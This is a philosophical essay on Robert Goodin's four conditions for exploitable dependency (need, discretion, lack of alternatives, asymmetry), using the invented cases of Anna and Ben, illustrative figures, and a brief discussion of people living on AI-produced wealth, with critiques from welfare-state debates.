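# When Dependence Can Be Exploited: Need, Discretion and the Lack of Alternatives

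## Dependence, vulnerability and exploitation: the background

In political philosophy, an exploitable dependency is a relationship in which one party relies on another for something it needs, and the other can take unfair advantage of that reliance. This can happen even when neither party is poor. The political theorist Robert Goodin set out conditions for this kind of dependency in the 1980s, while defending the welfare state against critics who thought it made people dependent.

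Suppose two people each receive $2,000 a month. Anna gets a pension, and the law fixes its amount. If a payment doesn't arrive, she can appeal and eventually go to court. Ben lives on money from a wealthy patron who happens to like him. The patron has paid on the first of the month for ten years and has never asked for anything in return. A survey of incomes would show no difference between Anna and Ben.

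Anna and Ben differ in how much they depend on another person's goodwill. If the patron asks Ben for a favour, such as a weekend's unpaid work on the house or silence about something he saw there, Ben has to consider whether refusing would put next month's rent at risk. Anna would still get her pension if she were rude to everyone at the pension office. The legislature can amend the pension law, but no official can stop her pension because she annoyed him.

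Dependence here means relying on someone else for a resource. The person who relies on the resource is the dependent, and the person, firm or state that supplies it is the provider. Dependence in this sense is very common. Amy Wax (2003), in *Social Welfare, Human Dignity, and the Puzzle of What We Owe Each Other*, lists children who live off their parents, students on government loans, homeowners who deduct their mortgage interest and the idle rich who live on trust funds. So Ben's problem can't simply be that he depends on somebody. A distinction in Cockburn's *Varieties of economic dependence* (2021) fits the case better. Dependence is "structural" when institutions transfer the money systematically, and "practical" when the transfer depends on somebody's decision. Anna's dependence is structural and Ben's is practical.

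Vulnerability is susceptibility to harm, and for Goodin the harm is to a person's interests. Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone. The unfairness is essential because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out, nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a weakness in an opponent's defence. Exploitation doesn't have to leave its victim worse off. The encyclopedia's entry recounts an example from John Locke in which a seller charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100, because he knows the captain has to pay. The captain may well be better off, with an anchor and a ship still afloat, but Locke still thought the sale unjust.

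Goodin argues that using another party's weakness for gain is unfair because it breaches the stronger party's duty to protect the weaker one. Ruth Sample argued in a 2003 book, which she revisits in *Exploitation and Consequentialism* (2016), that accounts such as Goodin's fail to capture what people find objectionable in standard cases of exploitation. She mainly disputes the explanation of why such conduct is wrong, rather than the judgment that it is wrong.

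### Vulnerable to whom, and for what

Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) treats vulnerability as a relation, although the phrase "the vulnerable" makes it sound like a personal trait. "One is always vulnerable to particular agents with respect to particular sorts of threats," he wrote (quoted in the blog essay *The Vulnerability Principle*). A claim that someone is vulnerable must therefore specify to whom and with respect to which interest. Ben is vulnerable to his patron with respect to his rent, but not to the patron's neighbour, who pays none of it. If a public hospital treats Ben free of charge, he may not be vulnerable to the patron with respect to his medical care.

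Goodin also required the agent to have a real choice about whether to cause the harm or avert it. He thought it odd to call a condemned man merely vulnerable to the hangman, since that harm is already certain. *Parental vulnerability* (Lotz, 2017) explains that for Goodin, vulnerability increases with the provider's control over the outcome and with how much the outcome affects the dependent's interests. A patron who supplies a tenth of someone's income is as free to stop as one who supplies all of it, but has far less power over that person's life.

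Formosa, in *The role of vulnerability in Kantian ethics*, finds this account too narrow because people are vulnerable to tsunamis as well as to other people, and to attack as well as to the withdrawal of something they depend on. The objection has some force against Goodin's formal definition, but less against his book as a whole, where he wrote that people can be vulnerable to natural threats, and to others' actions as well as their omissions. In any case, the relevant threat to someone who lives on another's money is an omission, namely that the provider stops paying.

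Goodin derives from this relation the principle that people have special responsibilities to protect the interests of those who are especially vulnerable to their actions and choices. He starts from duties that nearly everyone accepts, towards family, friends, clients and compatriots. The traditional explanation is that people took on these duties voluntarily, through a promise, a contract or something similar. In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (1985), an article from the same year as the book, Goodin replies that the duties come from the other person's vulnerability and not from voluntary commitment as such. He describes duties as, more often than not, "things that just happen to you," and many of these relationships are less voluntary than they look. Children do not choose their parents, and a patient in an emergency does not choose the doctor in any serious sense.

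If vulnerability creates the duty to a child or a client, it should create a duty wherever it exists, including among strangers. Far more people are vulnerable to what a person chooses to do, alone or together with others, than that person has made promises to. Goodin concluded that state welfare services are morally on a par with what people do for family and friends, and that the welfare state is a suitable way for people to meet some of these wider duties together.

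Ben's patron never promised him anything. If duties come only from voluntary commitments, the patron can stop paying tomorrow without wronging anyone. On Goodin's principle he still has a duty, because after ten years Ben would lose his home without the money, and the patron decides whether Ben gets it.

Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, are sympathetic to this but raise two difficulties. Goodin holds that the history of a relationship is irrelevant to the responsibilities in it: what counts is the dependent's need and the other party's capacity to meet it. Rogers and her co-authors, who follow the philosopher Eva Feder Kittay here, answer that it often matters how one person came to be at another's mercy. This seems right, at least about what the provider owes. A patron who talked Ben into giving up a good job has more to answer for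 than one who found him already out of work. (On the dependent's own part in his troubles Goodin has held firm. In *Against Personal Responsibility for Welfare* (2009) he argued that, once one separates choice from chance, only a small share of the responsibility for a bad outcome typically falls on the person who suffers it.)

Rogers and colleagues also see a problem with the word "protect". A principle of protecting people does not require anyone to promote their agency, and a provider with a duty to protect may start deciding what is good for them. They cite the Northern Territory Emergency Response, an Australian federal intervention in Aboriginal communities that followed a report on child sexual abuse. In their view, a policy ostensibly meant to protect vulnerable people created new vulnerabilities. This is a serious concern for anyone who relies on Goodin's principle to defend public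 support, because the principle can justify more control over dependents as easily as more security for them.

### The quarrel over welfare in the 1980s

Goodin was writing against American conservatives, who pushed for sweeping welfare reform throughout the 1980s as the phrase "welfare dependency" spread from the United States to other English-speaking countries. *Welfare dependency*, Arthur's history of the idea for the Australian Parliament, shows that the worry was much older than the phrase. Nineteenth-century reformers had called dependency pauperism and compared relief to a drug and a contagious disease. The modern worry was again largely about character. Charles Murray, whose book *Losing Ground* (1984) attacked the American welfare state, described dependency as "a state of mind as much as it is an economic plight." In a radio address on February 15, 1986, President Ronald Reagan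 said that government programs had ruptured the bonds holding poor families together and that welfare had usurped "the role of provider" (Reagan Library, 1986).

Goodin did not deny that people on welfare depend on the state, but he asked what was supposed to be bad about it. His answer, which Cockburn quotes from Goodin's 1988 book *Reasons for Welfare*, was that "the problem of dependency is the problem of exploitation." The book defends the welfare state as a way to protect needy people from exploitation by those with discretionary control over resources. If he is right, Murray and Reagan picked the wrong target, because a legal right to a benefit leaves people less open to exploitation than having to take whatever an employer, a relative or a charity offers.

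The critics could fairly reply that this was never their complaint. A reviewer of Goodin's work in the magazine Reason (1999) suspected they meant that unconditional payments fail to prepare people for adult life because they don't teach them to make a living. Wax, answering a wider group of welfare's defenders, concedes that complete self-reliance is impossible and that everyone is interdependent. She bases her case on what she calls conditional reciprocity, under which the group supports members who fall on hard times, and in exchange they owe it a reasonable effort to support themselves first.

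Neither reply refutes Goodin, because his analysis is about being at someone's mercy. It does not settle whether benefits weaken character or what recipients owe to the people who pay for them. A person can lose the habit of work while living on a pension that nobody can use against her, and a hard worker can be at the mercy of the only employer in town. The two concerns do conflict over work conditions, though, because somebody must judge whether the recipient has tried hard enough, and that person then has some power over her.

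### Receiving help and relying on it

In *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State* (1985), Goodin insists that relying on state assistance is importantly different from merely receiving it. In ordinary terms, someone relies on assistance when she would be in serious trouble if it stopped. Suppose Anna's neighbour, a retired surgeon with a large portfolio of shares, draws the same amount in state pension as Anna does. If the state cancelled the pension, Anna would lose her flat, while the surgeon would only be annoyed. Only Anna relies on the pension, so only she is seriously vulnerable to whoever controls it.

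Official statistics tend to measure dependence by the receipt of benefits. Arthur cites the US Department of Health and Human Services, which defines a family as dependent if more than half its income in a year comes from certain programs and is not associated with work. This definition leaves out savings, relatives and whatever else the family could fall back on. Murray and other critics offered a better test of reliance when they asked how many people would fall into poverty if the state withdrew its payments. Cockburn questions why anyone should ask this only about people on benefits. He suggests also asking how many landlords could carry on living as they do if rental contracts were abolished.

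The test also applies to what people depend on after a benefit ends. Goodin argued that "self-reliance", as its advocates in the 1980s used the word, meant relying on families in practice. Relatives necessarily have discretion over what they give, while officials who administer a welfare right need not have any. Reagan complained that welfare had taken over the role of provider, but the family provider it replaced could refuse to help. A woman who loses her benefit and moves back in with her father is still dependent, and has moved from something like Anna's position to something like Ben's.

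Goodin's claim is about what welfare rights make possible, and actual programs can fall short of it. Cockburn's example is Universal Credit, a British benefit paid to one person in each household, which has raised fears that the payee will abuse their power over the others. Recipients of state support may also have to document their job applications, attend scheduled meetings and obey rules about who lives in their home. Still, these obligations are open to public scrutiny in a way that a father's or a husband's demands usually are not.

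### Living on wealth that AI produces

Goodin was writing about pensions, benefits and families. His analysis is now also relevant to an "AI-supported population", meaning people who would live mainly on income or services produced by AI rather than on their own labour. Cockburn cites the political economist Andrew Sayer, who observes that people with little property depend on those who own the assets, but that the owners also depend on workers to produce the goods that give their money its value. Workers can strike or quit, which gives the owners a reason to bargain. If AI came to do most of the work, that reason would weaken. People would then depend on the owners, or on a state that taxed them, and would have much less to withhold.

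One proposed answer is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without a means test or a work requirement. Cockburn describes the hope that it would free people in one step from vulnerable dependence on the state and on employers. That would put everyone in roughly Anna's position, including her remaining risk that lawmakers can change the law. This risk looks larger if most of the population has no wage to fall back on.

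Four questions follow, and they apply to Ben as much as to a whole population.

- Goodin named need, discretion, the lack of another source and unequal power as the conditions that make a dependency exploitable. Does it take all four, and what exactly does each require?
- Does a provider wrong a dependent only by taking advantage of him, or already by having the power to?
- Would people who lived on AI-produced wealth meet the conditions, and would it matter whether the provider was a state, a fund or a firm?
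- Which institutions could remove which condition, and which would only move the power to someone else?

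## Goodin's four conditions and the argument built on them

Goodin listed the conditions in 1988, in a chapter for J. Donald Moon's collection *Responsibility, Rights, and Welfare*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the list. There are four conditions, "all of which must be present" if a dependency is to be exploitable:

1. The relationship between the two parties is asymmetrical.
2. The dependent (Goodin's "subordinate party") needs the resource that the provider (his "superordinate") supplies.
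3. The dependent relies on one particular provider for it.
4. The provider has discretionary control over the resource, so it can grant it, refuse it or attach terms as it likes.

The same elements appear in Goodin's 1985 book. In *Vulnerability*, Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) summarise his argument that unequal relationships give the stronger party an opportunity to exploit the weaker, particularly when the stronger party has discretion over something the weaker party depends on and cannot get elsewhere.

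Ben meets all four conditions. He needs the money for rent, nobody else would give it to him, the patron can stop whenever he likes, and losing Ben would do the patron little harm. Anna meets three of them. She needs her pension, has no other income, and cannot hurt the pension office. But the office has no discretion over whether to pay her, and on Goodin's list that is enough to make her dependence different in kind from Ben's.

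Goodin's wording makes each condition necessary but does not quite make the four together sufficient, because it leaves at least one gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody can take unfair advantage of a person without getting some advantage from him. A provider that holds all the power in a relationship but wants nothing the dependent has, not even flattery, could abandon him but would have no reason to exploit him. The dependent may not be better off as a result. The encyclopedia cites the philosopher Will Kymlicka on the unemployed, who may be worse off shut out of the labour system than they would be exploited inside it.

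### What asymmetry adds

A relationship is asymmetrical, as the term is used here, when the provider can harm the dependent far more by ending it than the dependent can harm the provider. This is different from a difference in wealth. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a hardware store owner raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a blizzard hits the town. He may be exploiting his customer even if the customer is much richer.

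The party who gains more from a deal can still be the weaker one. A surgeon who overcharges for a life-saving operation gets a large fee, but the patient gains far more by surviving. According to the encyclopedia, the surgeon has power over the patient because he has so little at stake that he can refuse the deal.

Asymmetry is a separate condition because the other three can hold in both directions. It adds very little in Ben's case, since he needs the money, can get it only from the patron, and the patron is free to stop. It matters more when two people depend on each other. Imagine that one farmer in a dry valley owns the only spring, another owns the only road to market, and no law obliges either to let the other use it. Each needs what the other owns, can get it only from him, and may be refused. But if the first farmer threatens to cut off the water, the second can threaten to close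 the road, so neither has much of an opening to exploit the other.

So asymmetry does not follow from the other three conditions. It does seem to consist of need, discretion and the lack of another source bearing more heavily on one side than on the other, which they do not do in the valley. It is also a matter of degree. If the owner of the spring has a full barn and can go six months without the road, while his neighbour's cattle will die within a week, the owner has power over his neighbour even though each depends on the other.

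Goodin wanted an exception of this kind because he did not think people could or should escape dependence altogether. Cockburn quotes his remark that total independence is "an illusory ideal" and counts him among several theorists who associate interdependence, at its best, with equality and reciprocity. Cockburn distrusts the word "interdependence" because it can hide differences between forms of dependence. The farmers are an example, since "interdependent" describes them equally well whether or not one can outlast the other.

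### Removing one condition

If all four conditions must be present, removing any one of them should be enough to prevent exploitation. This is attractive to reformers, who can work on whichever condition is easiest to change without having to make people rich, break up every monopoly or abolish need.

Suppose one company supplies all the water in a town, and a statute fixes its price and obliges it to serve every household that pays. The households can't live without water or get it anywhere else, and no single household matters to the company, so three of Goodin's four conditions hold in full. But if the manager asked a customer for a weekend's unpaid work, the customer could refuse without fear of losing her water. Goodin's claim holds in this case, as long as the statute covers supply as well as price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a rescuer who is the only person able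 to save someone. If the law bans him from charging an exorbitant fee, he may well accept a reasonable one, since that is better than nothing, but he may also sail away without helping. A price cap leaves him free to decide whether to help, and he can still favour people who have pleased him.

Even a good statute leaves some discretion. The water company probably decides whose burst pipe to mend first, and a customer who has quarrelled with the manager may have a long wait. But she would lose much less this way than if the company could refuse her water altogether, and the manager could get much less out of her.

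A harder case for Goodin is a rich uncle who pays for his niece's skiing holidays when he feels like it. She can't afford them herself, nobody else would pay, and he could stop tomorrow without losing anything. Need is the only one of Goodin's conditions that is missing, so by his list she is not open to exploitation. In one respect this seems right, because she can tell her uncle what she thinks of him and still have a home and enough to eat. But people put up with a lot for things they merely want. If the niece runs his errands all year and laughs at his jokes about her husband because she is afraid of losing the holidays, it is not odd to say that he is exploiting her. The philosopher Allen Wood, whose account Mackenzie and colleagues compare with Goodin's, would agree, because he thinks the weakness an exploiter uses can come from a person's desires or character as well as from her needs.

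Goodin's claim that "all must be present" therefore looks too strong for exploitation in general, but it is easier to defend for dependency that calls for a public remedy. Few people would want the government to supervise the uncle, and Goodin described his principle of protecting the vulnerable as "first and foremost an argument for aiding those in dire need."

### A numerical illustration

Goodin gives no numbers. The household below and its figures are invented only to show how the conditions work together.

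The household receives $30,000 a year from a provider. If the provider stopped paying, the household could get at most $10,000 a year elsewhere. Each dollar lost above a floor of $15,000 counts once, and each dollar lost below it counts three times, because below the floor the household starts to go without food and heating. If the provider withdrew, the household would lose $15,000 above the floor and $5,000 below it, a weighted loss of $15,000 + (3 × $5,000) = $30,000.

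Now the provider asks for something. The household believes that the provider will keep supporting it if it complies, but that there is a 50% chance of losing the support if it refuses. Refusing then has an expected cost of 0.5 × $30,000 = $15,000. The household would accept any demand that cost it up to that amount, which is half of what it lives on.

| Case | Weighted cost of withdrawal | Probability of withdrawal after a refusal | Largest demand the household would accept |
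|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30,000 | 0.5 | $15,000 |
| Alternative worth $28,000 | $2,000 | 0.5 | $1,000 |
| Rule that makes withdrawal unlikely | $30,000 | 0.02 | $600 |
| No extra weight below the floor | $20,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 |

A good alternative and a firm rule each remove nearly all of the provider's leverage. The provider is still as free to stop the money in the second case, where the household has a good alternative, and the household would still be as badly off without the money in the third, where the rule applies. The largest acceptable demand is the probability that the money stops multiplied by the cost to the household if it does, so the demand falls to zero if either the probability or the cost is zero. This fits Goodin's requirement that all four conditions hold.

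Removing need has a different effect. Without the triple weight, the whole sum is something the household would merely like to keep, as in the niece's case, and the provider could still extract $10,000. Need raises the price a provider can ask, but people will also pay to keep something they only want, if they want it enough.

The floor also means that the first few thousand dollars of outside income give the most protection, at least if a floor of this kind is realistic. Raising the alternative from $10,000 to $15,000 would cut the largest acceptable demand from $15,000 to $7,500, but the alternative would have to rise by a further $15,000 to remove the remaining $7,500.

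The table has no separate column for asymmetry because asymmetry affects the probability of withdrawal. A provider who would suffer from ending the relationship is less likely to end it. A household that supplied something the provider could not replace might face a withdrawal probability of 0.1, and would then accept demands of up to $3,000.

The calculation also assumes that the household's support is safe if it complies. The provider's leverage depends on how much complying reduces the risk of losing support. If the support has a 30% chance of ending next year whatever the household does, that is frightening, but it gives nobody leverage over the household. Anna's risk that the legislature will cut pensions is largely of this kind, because she can't reduce it by being polite to officials.

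The model leaves out a great deal. Its household knows the odds, whereas Ben has only ten years of regular payments to go on and doesn't know what his patron would do if he refused a request. The model includes only one demand, although a provider who gets his way once may well make another. It values every demand in dollars, which is a poor way to represent sex, silence or a vote. It also assumes that the household is risk-neutral, even when it faces an even chance of losing its home. Finally, the model measures how much a provider could get, but not whether taking it would be wrong. It would count a surgeon's reasonable fee for a life-saving operation as a demand that the patient accepts, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is surely right that such a surgeon exploits nobody.

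### From the conditions to welfare rights

*Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* contains the claim that a welfare state, unlike more individual forms of help, can satisfy the criteria of a morally acceptable dependency. The four conditions explain what Goodin has in mind. Panitch and Horne, in *Vulnerability, Health Care, and Need*, reconstruct his case for the welfare state, and with his remarks on families added it runs roughly as follows:

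1. People in dire need depend on whoever can meet the need, and this opens them to exploitation.
2. Everyone has a duty to protect those who are vulnerable in this way. The duty covers preventing exploitation by others as well as refraining from it.
3. Preventing exploitation requires meeting people's basic needs.
4. Relatives, friends and charities have discretion over what they give, so they can turn a needy person away arbitrarily.
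5. State agencies can work under rules that make need a sufficient ground for a claim.
6. People should therefore meet the duty together, through a welfare state that gives the needy enforceable rights.

The comparison between charity and the state depends on the fourth and fifth steps. A generous charity might meet every need in a city, which would satisfy the third step, but still leave the whole population in Ben's position. Families have discretion over what they give almost by definition. A father who pays because a court has ordered him to is no longer deciding whether to help, and his daughter now has something like a right. The claim about state agencies concerns only what is possible. Several critics of the welfare state argue that, in practice, the state also exerts power over the people it supports.

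Ben-Ishai's *Towards a Revised Conception of Social Citizenship* collects several of these criticisms. The political theorist Eric Gorham argues that citizens have to subject themselves to official procedures to receive what they have a right to. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied American poor relief, argue that the state has used it to control workers. They say the state degraded those who stayed on relief so thoroughly that everyone else would "offer themselves to any employer on any terms."

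The second criticism would be more serious if applied to Goodin, because welfare rights serve two purposes in his argument. They remove officials' discretion over recipients, and the benefits give recipients another source of support in their relationships with employers and relatives. Cockburn stresses the second purpose, saying that Goodin wanted people to have enough that they would not be forced into desperately unfair bargains in the market. A benefit that nobody can bear to claim doesn't help a worker facing a bad employer, however strictly officials follow the rules. Ben-Ishai's proposed reply is that such cases are incomplete versions of the ideal and do not discredit it. Goodin could say the same, since he claims only that welfare rights need not leave officials with discretion. But he would then be defending a welfare state that meets certain standards, which many actual ones do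 not.

A defender of charity might object that help with conditions attached is better than no help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general version of this argument, the "non-worseness claim". If someone has the right to refuse a deal, then making it can't be worse than refusing it, provided that both sides benefit, both consent and no third party is harmed. On this view, a soup kitchen that requires its guests to sit through a sermon is no worse than one that closes.

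Goodin has two answers. By his second step, those who can help don't have every right to refuse, so the claim doesn't apply to them. The comparison also leaves out a third possibility. The customer in the blizzard could pay $30 for a shovel or go without, but the owner could also charge his normal price of $15. A legal right to a meal corresponds to the $15 shovel, and charity with strings attached looks much worse compared with that right than compared with no meal.

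The first step starts with people already in need. According to Reason, David Schmidtz, who debated welfare with Goodin in a later book, thought this approach static and preferred to ask how to make people less likely to need help in the first place. That is a good strategy by the logic of the four conditions, since removing need also removes the exploitable dependency. But it can't be the whole strategy, because children, the sick and the very old will need support under any policy.

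Goodin also drew a less familiar conclusion, that the state should meet needs with services rather than cash wherever possible, because the purpose is to prevent exploitation and not to satisfy preferences or give people more freedom in the market. He has a point, since a violent husband or a loan shark can take a woman's cash but not her hip operation. But cash has an advantage under Goodin's own third condition, because somebody with money can change landlords, while a tenant in public housing may have only one landlord to turn to. Neither form seems likely to be safer in every case.

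Panitch and Horne object to the argument's foundations, calling vulnerability a "mere middle-man" in it. They say that people are obliged to act by the harm that threatens those in need, here exploitation, and that calling the needy vulnerable only says that they are at risk of it. Mackenzie and colleagues lean the same way, treating vulnerability as a sign of obligations that come from harm or need. This may well be right, but it would change Goodin's wording more than his argument. The risk of exploitation still explains, as need alone does not, why a needy person should have a right to help and not just rely on a friend's generosity.

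Their second objection is that a duty to prevent harm by meeting basic needs gives no obvious reason to provide health care to everyone, to cover more than a bare minimum, or to stop people from trading their coverage for cash. Goodin would probably accept much of this. A summary of *Reasons for Welfare* from OeAW, the Austrian Academy of Sciences, describes the book as a defence of the minimal welfare state that does not rely on the Old Left's hope that welfare is a first step towards an ideally just society. Still, the four conditions offer one reason to cover everybody. If a benefit goes only to the needy, somebody has to decide who is needy, and that decision can reintroduce discretion.

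### Duties to strangers

The political scientist Jeffrey Obler was an early challenger of the argument's second step. In *Defending the Welfare State* (Obler and Goodin, 1986), he disputed Goodin's view that duties to "needy strangers" and duties within a family have a common source, and Goodin replied. The exchange appeared in the *American Political Science Review*, which had published Goodin's article the year before.

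In his book the year before, Goodin had used an example to support the idea that vulnerability is the common source of these duties. A badly injured man tells a passer-by, the only other person around, to call an ambulance. The two are strangers and the passer-by has promised nothing, but Goodin held that he has a special responsibility to make the call. If vulnerability can create a duty between strangers, the duties of parents may only be a more familiar example of the same thing.

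Margaret Urban Walker raised a closely related objection in 1998, which Susan Dodds sets out in her chapter of the volume by Mackenzie and colleagues. Walker distinguishes "vulnerability-in-principle" from "dependency-in-fact". Millions of people have urgent needs that somebody could relieve, so they are vulnerable in principle to a vast number of others. A child, by contrast, depends in fact on two particular people. Walker argues that Goodin's persuasive examples are all of the second kind. In each, an existing relationship or circumstance determines who must help, so the examples can't show that vulnerability by itself would determine this among strangers.

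This is a good objection, and it partly applies to the ambulance case too. The passer-by has a duty partly because he is the only person there. If he were in a crowd, or if the injured man were replaced by a million people short of rent, it would no longer be clear who owes what to whom. Goodin can reply that this is why people need a state, which collects money from everyone and gives one agency the job of paying it out. That is a sensible way to organise a duty people already share, but it does not show that they share it. Mackenzie and colleagues doubt that Goodin succeeded in deriving such broad obligations from special relationships.

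The preference for rights over charity holds even if Obler was correct and duties to strangers have some other source, such as common citizenship or a fair return for keeping the law. Anyone who accepts a duty to support the needy on those grounds still has to choose how to carry it out, and a method that leaves the recipient at somebody's mercy is still worse. The objection matters much more when the argument is addressed to people who deny owing strangers anything, because Goodin hoped to persuade them by starting from the duties they already accept toward their own children.

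Walker also argued that vulnerability and responsibility can each give rise to the other. Children depend on their parents in particular partly because law and custom make parents responsible for raising them, and Dodds adds that the authority that comes with this responsibility keeps other people from stepping in. A legal right to welfare can have a similar effect. Once a statute makes one agency responsible for supporting disabled people, their relatives may stop saving for them and local charities may close. The right removes officials' discretion, but it also leaves recipients with fewer other sources of support. If a later legislature restored that discretion, recipients would be more vulnerable than they were before the right existed.

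## Need: what the dependent cannot do without

Of Goodin's four conditions, need best separates a dependency that calls for a public remedy from one that is merely awkward. Panitch and Horne take their account of need from a 1984 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose view they express with the formula "X needs Y in order to Z", as in "Ben needs money in order to pay his rent". Frankfurt thought that every need has this form and that its moral importance comes entirely from the purpose. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, an arsonist may need a match to start a fire, but that gives nobody a reason to give him one. For Frankfurt, a need matters morally only if the person will suffer harm unless somebody meets it.

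A want can be stronger than a need and still fail this test. Frankfurt also recognised cases between the two. Some people need a thing only to satisfy a desire they could give up, like a niece who needs her uncle's money to ski. Others need it to satisfy a desire they can't get rid of, such as an addiction. A sick person needs medicine whatever she desires. Frankfurt held that refusing the addict or the patient harms them, while refusing someone like the niece does not.

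The addict is a useful test of Goodin's condition. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, argues that people need something only if it would make their lives both less bad for a time and better on the whole from now on. Drowning one's sorrows in alcohol doesn't meet this standard, because it does lasting damage for temporary relief. An addict may not need his drug by this standard either, yet his dealer has great power over him because the addict dreads the next few days without it. Colton's standard seems right for deciding what a welfare state should supply, but Frankfurt's is better for identifying who can be exploited.

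Some philosophers doubt that need has any force of its own. Brian Barry argued in 1965 that if people always need things for some further end, only the ends are worth discussing. David Wiggins replied that in serious cases, avoiding harm is part of what "need" means, not a further end. Goodin doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on either view whoever controls the supply of what someone needs can decide whether the harm happens.

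### Needs that somebody already meets

Ben eats well and pays his rent on time with his patron's help, but he still needs food and housing, so he still meets the need condition, one of the four. His need is "dispositional", like the need for sleep that everyone has as a general fact about human beings. Only someone short of sleep has an "occurrent" need for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that only an occurrent need gives other people a reason to help, so nobody has to offer a bed to someone who has just slept well.

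Someone who has enough doesn't need more help, but can still be in another person's power. Suppose a man on a small island gets all his food, and plenty of it, from one boat owner. Nobody has a reason to send him more, but he and the boat owner both know that the owner could make him go hungry within days.

Colton notes that a person "in need" lacks something, but a person can also need what he already has. On Colton's analysis, someone needs a thing if two conditions hold. Without it, his life would for some period be below a satisfactory level and worse than it would be with it. His life from now on would also be worse in total. Both conditions hold for the islander's deliveries, so he needs them however well he ate today. Because of the second condition, a person does not need to avoid a sacrifice that leaves him better off overall. For example, an airline passenger who takes a later flight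 for a good sum of cash does not need to avoid the dull afternoon at the airport.

A generous provider can even increase the dependent's need. If Ben signs a lease on a better flat because the payments have always come, he has more to lose when they stop.

Colton's analysis creates a difficulty for Goodin's list, though, because whether someone needs a particular thing depends on what else he could get. Someone stranded in the desert at sunset needs a dune buggy, and if the only one around is green, he needs a green one. If a red one stood beside it, he would not need the green one. Similarly, if there were two rival boats, the islander would still need food, but he would not need either owner's. Goodin's condition is therefore better read as a need for a kind of resource, here food, than as a need for this boat owner's food. Otherwise it would already include the lack of another source,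 which Goodin lists separately.

People also need protection against harms that may never come. Colton imagines a bomb with a 70% chance of going off. Anyone nearby needs to get away, even though they might be unharmed if they stayed. To cover such cases, Colton compares expected values, which weight each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year is worth 60 points to Ben with the money and 10 without it, and that 50 is satisfactory. If there is a 30% chance that the patron stops paying, the expected value of Ben's year is (0.7 × 60) + (0.3 × 10) = 45. A guarantee that cut the chance to 5% would raise the expected value above 50, to 57.5. So Ben needs the guarantee as well as the money, even if the patron would have paid all year without it.

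Ignorance complicates this. Someone who drinks from one of two cups, and then learns that one was poisoned, will want an antidote even if he chose the harmless cup. Colton says the drinker needs it only relative to his goal of improving his odds, since he was never in danger. Ben may be in the same position, if his patron has privately resolved never to stop supporting him. But Ben doesn't know that, so he may still do what the patron asks for fear of losing that support.

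### Where need begins

The harm of going without a resource clearly varies in degree along more than one dimension, but Goodin's condition is written as if a person either needs the resource or doesn't. Wiggins separates how bad the harm would be from how urgently someone must act to prevent it, and also asks whether a substitute would do. Urgency deserves more attention than it gets in discussions of dependence, because a right of appeal is worth much less to a person who will run out of insulin before the hearing.

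Philosophers have set the threshold at very different levels. Colton puts it fairly high, at a life that is going well. He appeals to ordinary talk, in which people ask what a friend needs when her life is only "okay" but not when it is going well. He also allows that people need some things that leave them below the threshold, such as a painkiller that dulls a bad pain without ending it. David Braybrooke ties need to four social roles (parent, householder, worker and citizen) and counts as basic whatever a person must have to carry them out. David Miller distinguishes basic needs, the conditions of a decent life anywhere, from societal needs, the conditions of a decent life in a particular society. Food is a basic need, and literacy is a societal need in a technologically advanced society.

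If Braybrooke or Miller is right, need covers far more than subsistence. A person without identification may be unable to open a bank account or sign a lease, and one without a phone may miss calls from employers and from his child's school. Whether credit is a need is less clear. People can be good parents and citizens without borrowing, but a landlord may turn away a tenant with no credit record, and a household with no savings may have to borrow to replace a broken boiler. Lacking identification or a phone also makes it harder to look for another source of food or income.

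A need can be separated from whatever satisfies it in a given place. This is the usual reply to sceptics who say that needs may be only desires that society now expects people to satisfy, since refrigerators, central heating and internet access were once luxuries. People needed to communicate with employers and officials long before the internet, and a letter was enough. Once employers stop reading letters, a person without a connection can't apply for work, even if he has no interest in the internet. The economist Amartya Sen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum*, similarly says that living without shame and entertaining one's friends takes more goods in a richer society. But needs don't depend entirely on local standards. In a country so poor that even twice the average income leaves people malnourished, someone can be well off by those standards and still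 lack what he needs.

The level of the threshold affects how much power a provider has. The example in the previous section set the household's threshold at $15,000. If a decent life in its society costs $25,000 instead, the weighted loss rises from $30,000 to $50,000, even though no payment has changed. Two households with the same income can therefore be more or less exploitable because they live in different societies.

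As with the niece's holidays, though, leverage doesn't begin at a threshold. James Griffin described a group of scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment for their health. The equipment is more plausibly a need, but anyone who controlled the library money would have more power over these scholars than anyone who controlled the gym. A threshold is more useful for deciding when the public should step in. Miller's societal needs seem a reasonable one, since a person whom landlords and employers won't deal with can't easily refuse anyone's terms.

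### Whether vulnerability adds anything to need

If need is this important, the concept of vulnerability may be unnecessary. Panitch and Horne raise this "middle-man" objection against Goodin and several later writers. The harm that follows from unmet needs is exploitation for Goodin, a loss of autonomy for Catriona Mackenzie and an inability to flourish for Martha Nussbaum. Panitch and Horne argue that in each theory, the harm and the unmet need supply the whole reason to act. They add that a word as emotive as "vulnerable" can do damage when people use it in place of a reason. The label has served to exclude pregnant women from medical research that might have benefited them.

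The best reply is to hold the need fixed and change the provider, as the example of Anna and Ben does. Both would lose their homes without the monthly $2,000, but only Ben has to hesitate before refusing his provider a favour. Goodin drew the same contrast between families and officials who administer welfare rights.

Frankfurt's formula can't express the difference because it contains a person, a thing and a purpose but no supplier. Formosa defines vulnerability as being susceptible to a harm from some source, and the patron can be that source.

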